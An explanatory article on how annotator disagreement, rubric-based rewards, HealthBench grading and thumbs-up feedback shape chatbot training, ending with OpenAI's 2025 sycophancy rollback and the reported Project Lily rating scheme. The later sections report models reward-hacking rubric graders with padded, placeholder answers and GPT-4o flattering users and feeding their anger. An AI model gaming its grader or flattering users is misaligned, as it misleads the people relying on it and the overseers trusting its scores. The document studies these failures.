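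The evidence for the philosophies also has problems. Jafari and colleagues take C's harm scores, which were the highest, to mean that C found the answers the most harmful. But in the printed rubric, a 5 for severity means "No foreseeable harm", so C apparently found them the safest. C could still have thought them inadequate as support, but the scores don't fit the paper's description of C as stricter throughout. The researchers also analysed the interviews to explain the scores, and people asked to justify their scores may give tidier reasons than the ones they used.

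Different standards therefore seem to explain much of the gap on boundaries, and an ambiguous scale let it grow so wide. On active listening, the three experts' averages differ by only 0.4 points, so generosity explains little of the disagreement, and the study can't distinguish scoring mistakes from different views of particular answers. With only three experts, it also can't distinguish a professional school of thought from one person's habits. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask others to repeat the study with more panels.

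### Split votes in ordinary preference data

Disagreement is also common when annotators judge everyday chatbot answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets with several labels per pair of answers. Four annotators compared each pair in MultiPref, and the HelpSteer2 data included the disputed items that NVIDIA had filtered out. They counted a pair as split if annotators disagreed about the better answer and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were split. Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

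The researchers then read samples of split pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request, with two valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
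| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Answering against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model says it can do | 4% | 4% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The two answers are 356 and 53 words long, so it is easy to see why people would disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes.

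The table is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Zhang and colleagues assigned the causes by reading the pairs themselves, and they checked their consistency on only 50 pairs from each dataset. Pairs that annotators agreed on may also differ in length, so a difference in length doesn't show that length caused the disagreement. Even so, so many pairs involve an obvious matter of taste that carelessness alone is a poor explanation for the disagreement.

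### What to do with a split vote

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) argues that how to handle disagreement depends on how subjective the task is. If annotators are counting how often a name appears in a document, any disagreement is a mistake. If they are identifying sexist language, they have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, and designers should keep the disagreement. Some of it will still be error, so Kraus and Kroll recommend a small pilot to test whether clearer instructions eliminate the disagreement.

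Suppose five annotators compare two answers, three choose A and two choose B. Designers have at least six options:

| Treatment | What the reward model receives | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A is better | Random slips |
| Adjudication, by discussion or a tie-breaker | The agreed or final verdict | A fact that some annotators missed |
| Rewriting the guidelines | A fresh set of votes | Wording that people read differently |
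| Dropping the pair | Nothing | Test sets that need a right answer |
| Keeping each person's label | Five votes, each linked to an annotator | Differences between people or groups |
| Training on the distribution | 60% prefer A | A population that really is divided |

Jafari and colleagues are sceptical of adjudication. They argue that one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy, and that long discussions might produce conformity instead of independent judgment. This is a good objection if the labels are meant to record what psychiatrists think, but it is weaker in a prescriptive scheme, where the developer has already decided what the chatbot should do and only needs annotators to recognise it.

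Rewriting the guidelines to raise agreement can also go too far. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers who wanted high agreement on which television programmes were violent. The researchers' detailed definitions put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a result that the annotators agreed on but few viewers would have accepted.

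Dropping split pairs would have removed many of the answers about suicide, which a developer should be least willing to ignore. Jafari and colleagues suggest sending such cases for human review. For general benchmarks, however, Zhang and colleagues recommend dropping them. In MultiPref, a language model judge picked a winner in 74% of split pairs, about as often as in pairs where annotators agreed. In another benchmark, they found six cases where a model answered an unclear request by asking what the user meant, and that model lost five of the six comparisons. Such a benchmark penalises a policy that many users would prefer.

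### A 3–2 split in the loss

With a majority vote, the reward model gets the same label for a 3–2 split as for a 5–0 one, and the loss is −log σ(r_A − r_B). To train on the distribution, developers weight the two possible labels by their share of the votes, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*:

loss = −0.6 log σ(r_A − r_B) − 0.4 log σ(r_B − r_A)

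| A's lead | Majority vote: loss | Push | Distribution: loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | widen, 0.50 | 0.69 | widen, 0.10 |
| 0.41 | 0.51 | widen, 0.40 | 0.67 | none |
| 2 | 0.13 | widen, 0.12 | 0.93 | narrow, 0.28 |

Training on the majority label always pushes A's score further ahead, while training on the distribution widens the lead only until it reaches ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41, and narrows any larger lead.

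Majority voting distorts the fitted gap less when there are other pairs, because B's kind of answer will win some of them. If 60% of people prefer A's kind, a majority of five will choose it in 68% of similar pairs, and the fitted gap will be ln(0.683 / 0.317), or 0.77, which makes the preference look nearly twice as strong as it is.

Five votes are also a rough estimate of public opinion. Even if 80% of people prefer A, a panel of five will split 3–2 for A about a fifth of the time. Developers can train the model on each vote separately instead of on the 60–40 split. The expected loss is the same, but Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, found that using separate votes worked better for image labels when each image had only a few votes. With many votes per image, the two methods did equally well.

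Even if a reward model learns the 60–40 split, the chatbot trained on it may not reflect that split. Reinforcement learning balances the difference in reward between the two answers against a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and β sets the strength of that penalty. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 1, the trained model will give A 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, it will give A 98% of the time and the answer the minority preferred only 2%.

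### Why a narrow gap is not enough

Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority labels and others on every annotator's label. They then tested whether a narrow gap between a pair's two scores could identify split pairs, where annotators disagreed. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a split pair has a narrower gap than an agreed one, where guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model scored 0.46 with majority labels and 0.44 with all labels. On HelpSteer2, both versions scored between 0.48 and 0.49. The scores are probably low because the responses in a split pair often differ visibly in length or format, so a model that has learned to favour one style gives them a wide gap.

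A narrow gap is also ambiguous, because the annotators may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer one answer and half the other. To tell these cases apart, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict a mean and a spread for each answer's score. They also used preference strength, treating a tie, a slight preference and a strong preference as increasingly large differences. These models identified split pairs better, with an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted preferences just as accurately. A model trained to predict the whole distribution of HelpSteer2's ratings reached 0.65, but even that is far from reliable detection.

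Fang and colleagues point out that comparisons can't determine the size of the spread. A mean difference of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 predicts a 60–40 split, and so does a difference of 2.5 with a spread of 10. They therefore add two coarse judgments of each answer, whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. If the low bar is at 0 and the high bar at 1, an answer that 84% of judges put above the low bar and 50% put above the high one has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. An answer that 69% put above the low bar and 50% put above the high one also has a mean of 1, but its spread is 2, so judges disagree about it more. Fang and colleagues report better results on four datasets, although they took the coarse judgments from reward models and language models instead of people.

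### Training on agreed or disputed pairs

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested how agreement in the training data affects a reward model. They used OpenAI's 2020 comparisons of Reddit summaries, some of which had more than 20 votes. Annotators split 11 to 11 on two readable summaries of a question about a road trip. All 22 rejected a summary that hardly made sense, of a post about dating a married man. Agreement therefore depends partly on how much the two summaries differ in quality, and a dataset with only unanimous votes may teach a model little beyond avoiding obvious faults.

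The researchers made four training sets of 2,000 pairs each, with the highest agreement, the lowest agreement, a mixture matching the original data, and a random selection. The mixture gave the most accurate reward model on a random test set, and the low-agreement pairs gave the least accurate. The researchers also compared each model's scores with experts' ratings of news summaries:

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
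|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixture | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

These are rank correlations, so 1 would mean the model and the experts put the summaries in the same order. The mixture did best on coherence and relevance but much worse than the high-agreement pairs on factual consistency, so a developer who cares most about accuracy might prefer the high-agreement pairs. The differences may also be partly due to chance. Gooding and Mansoor say the random set was close in composition to the mixture, yet the two sets' correlations for factual consistency are 0.69 and 0.35.

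More recent work suggests that disputed labels do little harm in training but make test results less informative. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes an experiment for chatbots with user-made personas, in which three annotators judged which of two replies was more engaging. The researchers trained reward models on unanimous pairs only, on all the labels, or on one randomly chosen label per pair. Tested on unanimous pairs, the models were 70.9%, 70.6% and 71.0% accurate, up from 66.8% before training. Tested on single random labels, they scored between 58.9% and 60.2%, against 59.0% before training, so noise in the test labels hid nearly all the improvement. In 2020, OpenAI's summarisation team had likewise kept doubtful labels for training and tested only on confident ones.

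The paper warns that this may not hold where facts matter more than taste. Clear instructions still help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that verified labels made under a clear protocol substantially improved reward models, though some preferences remained impossible to settle.

### Recording who the annotator is

A 3–2 split means something different if the three voters share a background that the other two don't. PRISM, the 2024 dataset of chatbot ratings, links every participant's scores to a survey of their background and views. For Community Alignment (2025), Meta recruited annotators in five countries and also recorded who they were. Developers can use such records to see whether a preference divides groups, or to fit separate reward models. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) describes a version of this that gives each annotator a separate classifier and combines the predictions only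 at the end. Kraus and Kroll note that projects like PRISM are hard to scale because they need so many resources.

An annotator's background isn't always the right thing to record. The three psychiatrists had all trained in the same country, described their approach as biopsychosocial, and practised cognitive behavioural therapy. Little of this would have predicted that C would insist on a disclaimer and A would not. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their clinical framework before they start labelling, but an answer as broad as "biopsychosocial" would not have revealed this disagreement. The designers would have had to ask the psychiatrists whether a chatbot must tell a user in distress that it isn't a professional.

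## HealthBench and rubric rewards: criteria written for each prompt

The three psychiatrists scored every answer on the same eight scales. For HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians instead wrote separate criteria for each conversation, and a language model checks answers against them. Developers can reuse such criteria as rewards in training. DeepMind could also reuse Sparrow's 23 rules, but the same rules applied to every conversation, so they couldn't cover the drug or warning a particular user needed.

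### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to *Dissecting HealthBench*. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AI Overviews on HealthBench questions, and about 30% of the criteria it used carry negative points. These describe things an answer shouldn't do, such as recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one, which is worth −8 points.

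Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example from their own company's medical assistant. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia has falling blood pressure and is still bleeding into a joint after treatment. The assistant recommends fluids and more clotting factor but gives no dose and never tells the clinician to call for help.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counts as |
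|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The score is the total for the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive points:

score = (−10 + 7) / (10 + 7 + 8) = −0.12

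Negative scores count as 0. The answer would have scored 17/25, or 0.68, if it had opened by telling the clinician to call the intensive care team, and 7/25, or 0.28, if it had put that advice at the end. Because the first two criteria overlap, an answer that leaves out the call for help loses 20 points, twice the value of either criterion alone. That penalty may be right for an emergency, but it is easy to miss when reading the list.

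Raising negative scores to 0 does little harm in a test, but it would be a problem in training. An answer that left out the fluids as well would total −10 points and also score 0, so a model would get no reward for learning to recommend them.

### How well the grader matches physicians

HealthBench uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to grade whether an answer meets each criterion. To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians make the same decisions. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyse the 60,896 physician judgments and cite OpenAI's macro F1 of 0.709 for the grader's agreement with physicians, which is about as high as agreement between physicians. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 judgments and got 0.707 for the grader and 0.681 for the physicians.

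Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so, like kappa, it gives a low score to a grader that always chooses the more common label. A grader that always chose "met" would agree with the physicians 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of 0.44.

The physicians' judgments cover only 34 criteria, which HealthBench reuses across many conversations. Agreement could be higher on the thousands of criteria written for single conversations, because checking whether an answer mentions fluids takes less judgment than deciding whether it suits the user's level of expertise, but these data can't confirm that.

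Physicians split on 22.5% of the cases, where a case is one answer checked against one criterion. Which physician did the grading explained only 2.4% of the variation in the labels, so there was little sign that some physicians were consistently more generous than others, as some psychiatrists were on some scales. The odds of a split were about 2.5 times higher when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest filling in the missing information, though this would remove only a small part of the disagreement.

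### Rubrics as Rewards

HealthBench uses rubrics only to test models, but *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used them for training. Language models wrote a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, usually from a reference answer. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the group-average method that DeepSeek had used for R1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded its answers, and the researchers tried two ways of turning the criteria into a reward.

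In explicit aggregation, the grader checks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the results:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The researchers set the weights by hand, at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10. This did better overall than the hand-set weights and avoids having to choose numbers, but nobody can see how the grader weighed the criteria against each other.

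The main baseline was a grader that gave a score from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Over this baseline, rubrics produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. One fixed list of generic criteria for every question did worse than rubrics written for each question.

A smaller experiment shows where the gain came from. The researchers trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

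| What the grader had in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the grader a reference answer produced about two thirds of the total improvement. Turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2 points, which is useful but much less impressive than 31%.

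GPT-4o-mini also graded the final HealthBench answers, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have received an inflated score. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable evidence because multiple-choice questions have known answers.

### Combining a rubric with other rewards

Some of the best results from 2026 use a rubric as only one part of the reward. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combine three scores, each between 0 and 1:

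reward = (rubric + code + α · overall) / (2 + α)

GPT-5 writes the rubric before training, and a grader marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met. Code checks exact requirements, such as a word limit or a forbidden phrase, and the code score is the share of these that the answer meets. The overall score, weighted by α, is the grader's rating of the whole answer. If a prompt has no requirements that code can check, the formula leaves out the code score and divides by 1 + α.

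On RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, the same grader scored 77.0 with the rubric alone and 80.0 when asked only for an overall score. Combining the two raised the result to 84.7, and adding code raised it to 85.1. Weng and colleagues explain that separate criteria can miss how the parts of an answer work together, while an overall score is unreliable on strict requirements.

The rubric was more useful in training. A model trained on overall scores alone went from 50.4 to 53.2 on a writing test, while one trained on the rubric alone reached 57.9. The model's average across the writing test and two tests of following instructions rose from 40.3 to 47.2 with the rubric, and to 49.9 with all three scores together. Training with an ordinary reward model based on preferences raised the average to 44.2. Four models trained with the full reward improved by an average of 4.7 to 8.7 points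 across five tests.

Rubrics can also help where answers can be checked. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work that penalises faulty reasoning steps in mathematics, which checking only the final answer would miss.

### What makes a criterion usable

The advice on writing criteria is fairly consistent. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, had annotators write yes-or-no questions that each test exactly one requirement, and a reviewer removed any that overlapped. The annotators worked only from the prompt so they wouldn't tailor the criteria to an answer they already liked. A grader should also be able to apply each criterion without looking anything up. The instructions in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) call for "The answer correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" instead of "mentions the creatinine value", because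 a wrong value would satisfy the second version. Each criterion also needs a stated weight, unless graders are told to count them all equally.

One of the published rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues contains a criterion that breaks several of these rules. The rubric is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood). The criterion, worth 3 points, requires the response to accurately incorporate the patient's weight "and his critical pH, PCO2, and HCO3 values into the explanation".

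This tests four things at once, and an answer that uses three of them correctly has no clear grade. It doesn't state the three blood values, so the grader has to find them in the question. It also overlaps with other criteria in the same rubric, because one already requires a calculation with 65 kg and another asks whether the answer recognises severe metabolic acidosis, which is mostly what the pH and HCO3 show. Only the PCO2 adds anything. A repaired version could be:

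*Explains that the PCO2 of 15 mmHg shows that the patient's breathing is compensating for the acidosis (1 point).*

The weight is lower because this supports the explanation but doesn't change the dose.

The same rubric also has a less obvious fault. Explicit aggregation adds 0.9 for each pitfall criterion the answer meets, so these criteria need to be worded so that an answer meets them by avoiding the mistake. But the one in this rubric begins "Does not mention the risks", so if it were scored as written, an answer would gain 0.9 for leaving the risks out.

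### Models learn what the grader will accept

A rubric removes some annotator errors but introduces grader errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. At regular intervals, they had three leading models check the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met.

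With GPT-4o-mini grading medical answers, all three rejected 39% of the new passes early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly passed only about 10% of all criteria. A grader can look acceptable on ordinary answers and still be a poor reward, because training pushes the model toward answers the grader wrongly passes. For the same reason, OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4.1 with physicians is limited evidence that GPT-4.1 would work well as a grader in training.

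In about a third of the wrong passes, the criterion had two requirements and the answer met only one. Splitting such criteria should make them harder to exploit as well as easier to grade. Other common errors were giving credit for a claim that the answer only implied, or for being on the right topic.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern. When they trained a model on medical rubrics and tested it on hard HealthBench questions, the score GPT-4o-mini gave it rose to 72%, while the score from a stronger grader peaked at 31.2% and then fell. Late in training, many answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria such as "well-organized" on every prompt.

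Their remedy is to ignore a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single trick is always rewarded. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison fair. Late in training, dropping about half the criteria raised the average score given by the stronger grader from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science.

Overlapping criteria weaken this remedy. If two criteria reward the same thing and each independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by dropping similar criteria together.

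On medicine, the best score was about the same with and without dropout, so the method mainly slows the decline. Stopping training at the right moment would work as well, but the training reward doesn't show when that is, and the stronger grader cost about 20 times as much. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal that needs no second grader. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. In each of their four main runs, this drop was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the three leading models' score peaked.

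### Qualities that nobody listed

Even a perfect grader would reward only what is in the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the three leading models chose the trained model's answers over the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4% when judging without it. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers became more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

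Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this is because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every way it could be wrong or long-winded. The evidence is correlational, and the judges were language models with their own biases, but a loss of nearly three points on conciseness is hard to dismiss.

One possible response is to add negative criteria, which penalize specific mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues describe a project in which models had learned to fool the grader with long evaluations of their own answers, and the developers proposed criteria to penalize this. But when Gunjal and colleagues removed the negative ("pitfall") criteria from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They think this is because a language model wrote the pitfalls, and predicting which mistakes matter takes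 human intuition and expertise. Physicians may write better ones, but nobody has tested this directly.

Another option is to adjust the score for the length of the answer. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, a 2026 test with 525 cases, does this, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). Adding an overall score, as Weng and colleagues do, could also help with qualities that are hard to list.

Developers can also revise the rubric during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) rewrites criteria in response to the model's errors and changes the weights of groups of criteria, while keeping the original requirements. *RubricArmor* (2026) objects that such revisions respond only to tricks the model has already used, and looks for ways to exploit a rubric before training starts. Developers can combine the two approaches, since testing in advance can remove the obvious loopholes and later revisions can deal with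 the rest.

### Arbitrary weights

*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because physicians weighted its criteria without a transparent reason for ranking one above another. The weights Gunjal and colleagues use in *Rubrics as Rewards* are no better justified. An answer that misses an essential criterion loses 1.0, but it can gain 1.2 by meeting four optional ones. When they removed the importance labels, the HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. This suggests that their weights didn't help, though it doesn't show that better ones wouldn't.

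Adjusting the weights automatically can lower performance. Yang and colleagues tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the model's answers differ. It scored 27.0%, compared with 28.2% when the weights were left unchanged, possibly because the model was learning to exploit those criteria.

Adding up points lets easy criteria make up for a missed critical one, and better point values can't fully solve this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) considers grouping criteria so that an answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion in the group. A grader can still check each criterion separately and leave the combining to a formula. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test with 30 criteria per case, gives no credit to answers that meet too few of them, with a threshold based on physicians' judgments. This prevents an answer from scoring well on a handful of easy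 points, but an answer could still pass while missing the most important criterion.

### Rubrics by people and by models

The strongest evidence for human rubrics comes from Zhang and colleagues, who had models choose the better of two answers in 1,147 pairs. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 57.8% of the time with rubrics it wrote and 84.9% with rubrics people wrote. Across seven models, the gap ranged from 22 to 28 points. Asking the models for more criteria didn't close it. With two human criteria per prompt, Gemini 3 Flash was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 58.0% using a full set of its own.

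One prompt reads, in full, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human-written rubric checks whether the answer points out that the interest rate is missing and asks for it. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that invents a rate of 3% scores higher than one that asks for the rate.

The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary prompts, because the researchers chose difficult pairs, including many where the worse answer was longer or looked more polished. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than chance on these pairs. Human rubrics didn't prevent every mistake. In one case, the grader noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, but chose it anyway because its explanation was better.

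In training, the difference was much smaller. In the experiment on HealthBench prompts, the physicians' rubrics did about as well as a model's rubrics based on reference answers, and only the rubrics written without reference answers did worse. A language model may therefore be good at turning a sound answer into criteria, but less good at working out what a sound answer needs. This fits *RubricRAG* (2026), which found that generated rubrics miss the detailed clinical criteria in human ones, and that showing a model rubrics for similar questions helps. However, in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), an automated method had a significantly higher win rate than human-written rubrics on research questions.

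In *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians revise rubrics that a model has drafted. Whether their work is worthwhile depends partly on how the scores will be used. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a test on pancreatic cancer, AI-written rubrics raised the average score by 17.9 points over human-curated ones, but 18 of 22 models stayed within one place of their original rank. A developer could have used either set to choose between models, but the AI-written set, on which the best model scored 95.2%, would have given a much more favorable impression of whether a model was safe enough for patients.

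## ChatGPT, 2025 and 2026: from thumbs-up to contractors' guidelines

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flatter users, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Monday OpenAI was withdrawing the update. One likely cause was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Unlike HealthBench, for which physicians wrote detailed criteria, these buttons come with no criteria. In 2026, leaked documents showed a different scheme at OpenAI, in which contractors follow written guidelines to rate answers to real users' prompts.

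### A vote with no stated criterion

A thumbs-up is a binary rating of one answer. OpenAI doesn't choose or train the people who give it, and nobody tells them what to judge. One user may click because the answer was correct, another because it agreed with them. In 2023, researchers found that even Anthropic's paid annotators tended to prefer replies that matched their own views.

Users can also vote before they find out whether the advice was any good. Someone who asks for an oven temperature may give a thumbs-up to a friendly answer of 200 °C, then discover an hour later that the cake has burned. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help in cases like the burned cake, but it might not help with a user who enjoys being agreed with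 and stays satisfied for months.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives a fuller account. It explains that reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines several reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added the thumbs data and changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI doesn't say what the primary signal was or how much weight each signal had.

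OpenAI often tests adjustments separately and then combines them, and in this case each had looked beneficial on its own. A made-up example shows how that can go wrong. Suppose the primary signal puts a candid answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and each of two changes moves the balance 0.6 points towards flattery. If the two answers start out equally likely and the penalty on drift has a β of 0.1, training gives these results:

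| Changes included | Candid answer's lead | How often the model gives the candid answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 | over 99.9% |
| Either one alone | 0.4 | 98% |
| Both | −0.2 | 12% |

A developer who tested each change alone would see almost no effect on the model's behaviour. When the changes are combined, even a small thumbs signal can do damage, because the other change has already removed most of the primary signal's lead.

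OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and it has published no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs data. It also says that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory does so in general. The episode is therefore decent evidence that thumbs data can favour flattery, but much weaker evidence of how much they contributed to it in this update.

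### What the tests missed

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual automatic evaluations, which generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it used some of the same information. OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the test too. OpenAI's researchers had seen this problem in 2019, when annotators who liked copied sentences trained and judged the summarisation model.

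OpenAI's expert testers talk to each new model before launch, and some reported that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, and its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the launch process.

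The managers went with the good numbers over a few testers' unease, which OpenAI now says was the wrong decision. The testers might have made a stronger case if somebody had asked them to rate every answer for flattery, because "slightly off" is hard to compare with a win rate, even when the tester is right.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the written standard wasn't the problem. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the April update as an example of the gap between such documents and what models do. When OpenAI published the first draft, *Model Spec* (2024), it said it intended annotators to use the document as guidelines for RLHF. But users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down don't have to follow the Model Spec and may not have heard of it.

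After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch. Most of these changes concern checks on a finished model. OpenAI did not say it would stop training on thumbs data, and there is a reasonable case for keeping some of it. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, so it could at least help the company find answers for trained annotators to examine.

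### Project Lily

In September 2026, the technology site 404 Media reported that OpenAI had hired hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the chatbot's replies (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*). Cox had seen instruction guides, Slack channels, prompts and the rating system. Other outlets repeated the details but mostly relied on the same leaked material, so their reports do not independently confirm the story.

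A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several answers. The ratings run from 1 to 7, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*. According to one of the guides, an excellent answer shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style.

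The written summary of intent is a good idea, because contractors have to guess what users want, as InstructGPT's annotators did. If two contractors give the same answer a 2 and a 6, their summaries may show that they understood the request differently. Contractors sometimes also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include where the person may live. The location would help explain why someone with an American recipe needs a temperature in Celsius.

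Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* gives the fullest list of criteria. They differ a lot in what a contractor needs to know to apply them:

| Reported criterion | What a contractor needs to judge it |
|---|---|
| Whether the answer addresses the question | A correct reading of the user's intent |
| Too many emojis | Only the answer, and a program could count them |
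| Claims to human experience, such as "I know what that's like" | Only the answer |
| "AI-speak" | A sense of how chatbots tend to write |
| Patronising tone | Some idea of what the user already knows |
| Sycophancy | Often, whether the user is right |

The rule about human experience is fairly precise. ChatGPT may say that it found some information, but it may not begin a sentence with "as a chef". The rule on sycophancy is much harder to apply, because contractors don't check facts beyond flagging obvious mistakes. Suppose a user writes, "350 °F is 200 °C, right?" and ChatGPT replies, "Yes, that's correct." The reply is sycophantic if the model agrees only because the user seems to want it to. But a contractor who doesn't check the conversion is unlikely to notice, because the tone is professional and the reply contains no praise, emoji or claim to be a chef.

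Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team evaluates accuracy. If so, another reward with enough weight could penalise the false "yes". But the guide also lists accuracy as part of an excellent answer, so a 7 from someone who checked only for obvious errors is easily mistaken for a sign that the answer is accurate. The risk is greatest for confident answers, where Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed the most errors.

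Some important conversations may also get fewer ratings. The guide tells contractors to escalate tasks that raise safety concerns or contain personal information. This is sensible, but if escalated tasks leave the rating queue, the labels will underrepresent conversations with people in distress. Flattery can do the most harm in those conversations, and lawsuits allege that GPT-4o's sycophancy contributed to several suicides.

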